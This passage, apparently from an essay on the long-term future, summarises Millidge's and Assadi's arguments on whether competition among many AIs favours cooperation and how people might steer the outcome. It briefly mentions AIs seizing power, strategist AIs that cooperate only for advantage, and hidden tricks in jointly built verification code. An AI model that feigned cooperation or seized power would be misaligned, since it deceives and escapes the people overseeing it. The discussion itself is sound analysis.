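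A real friend and a strategist who cooperates only for advantage look the same from outside as long as the chance of further dealings stays high. Competition might still favour real friends if others could recognise them, because most agents would rather have a partner who will not turn on them at the end. AIs that can read one another's minds could see such concern, so the openness that Millidge thinks might make honesty redundant could instead favour agents that really care about others. But a strategist that could bind itself by altering its own program would be just as safe to deal with, even if it cared about no one.

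The commenter applies the same reasoning to play, anger and curiosity, much as Yudkowsky had argued that an efficient agent does not need boredom. The commenter agrees with Millidge that spare resources do not reliably make things good, but adds that competition doesn't either, because no natural force does.

Another reader compared such AIs to corporations, whose reputations and agreements are useful. But a world containing only corporations would, like Bostrom's uninhabited society, have no one to benefit from their cooperation.

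Millidge conceded most of this. He wrote that competition does not always or systematically produce goodness, though it can, and did in human evolution. Many kinds of competition may lead to cooperation, but that cooperation need not include humans or rest on values that people consider good. Another commenter noted that people have been kind mainly to others of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

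What remains of Millidge's case gives a reason to expect bargains, reputations and more than one way of life in a world of many AIs, which is more than Alexander allowed for in his essay. It gives less reason to expect that anyone in that world would be happy, and even less to expect that they would care about us.

### Letting people decide

If competition only sometimes produces values worth having, people may want to set the outcome themselves. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks what that would take. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. By this definition, an evolutionary future need not be bad.

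Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers, but an acre of crops supported more people than an acre of hunting ground, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, since no one had chosen it.

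People today have more room to choose, but he warns that this may not last. Like Bostrom, he thinks that population growth could push incomes back towards subsistence. Technology also changes too fast for any set of institutions to defeat all the others before conditions change again. If technology stopped advancing, selection could eventually leave only one set. Waiting is risky too, because competition can change what the competitors want. If their descendants eventually gain the power to choose, they might choose something that nobody would choose now.

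Assadi finds three ways to prevent this. A world government could forbid practices that win but that nobody wants. It might arise by agreement, or by conquest if one country's economy suddenly grew much faster than the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi imagines a similar leap taking a country from 15% to 95%. Matching Britain's growth relative to everyone else would take the country to only about 76%, though that might well be enough for conquest. A world government would also have to last, because even a million years is a small part of the time life on Earth has left.

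The second way is for independent powers to make agreements and keep them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day. Nobody could keep the best spot for long, and the fishers enforced the scheme themselves. States find this harder because each fears the others will break their word once they are stronger. They could deposit money that they would forfeit if they cheated, or jointly build machines to enforce a treaty.

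But shared machines can contain hidden tricks. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write harmless-looking code for checking that nuclear warheads were real before their owners dismantled them. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. This makes Assadi doubt confident claims that advanced AIs will easily prove their intentions to one another. If those AIs resemble today's systems, they may understand their own workings no better than people understand their own brains.

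The last way is to make defence so strong that a community can ignore its competitors. Some island foragers kept their way of life while farmers had no ships that could reach them. In space, distance might protect communities in the same way. People with uncompetitive values could compete as hard as anyone until they were out of reach, and then spend their resources on what they value. They would have to be patient for a very long time and still value the same things at the end.

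Assadi turns the three conditions into a minimum probability. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three fail, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability after the first supposes that the earlier conditions have already failed. Someone who gives each condition a 30% chance of holding must put an evolutionary future at 0.7³, or about 34%, at least. To get below 1%, she would have to be about 79% confident in each. These figures leave out futures in which people die out or AIs seize power first.

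The minimum is conditional because Assadi defines a future as evolutionary only if almost nobody would have chosen it. Competition must therefore go unchecked and also have an unwelcome result. If Millidge's hopes for cooperative values came fully true, all three conditions could fail and people might still get roughly what they would have chosen.

Assadi thinks fitness and goodness may be related, since the present world contains much that is good and owes a great deal to evolution, but he sees no reason to expect a perfect match. Suppose a thousand ways of life compete, fitness and goodness both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The fittest will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in fitness but only about 1 above average in goodness, while the best will be about 3.2 above average in goodness. The winner of the competition would then be better than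 most of the alternatives but far worse than the best. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on how much more the best would be worth, which Assadi leaves open.

He is cautious about acting on the worry. If competition matters because leaders have little power over events, they probably have little power to stop it, and a push for world government could bring on a tyranny. Agreements among independent powers seem more promising to him. His standard for a chosen future is low. Some group of people would only have to decide, once, what goals to give the AIs that would enforce the rules from then on. A dozen executives or a dictator could meet that standard without asking the piano teacher or anyone else what they wanted to keep.
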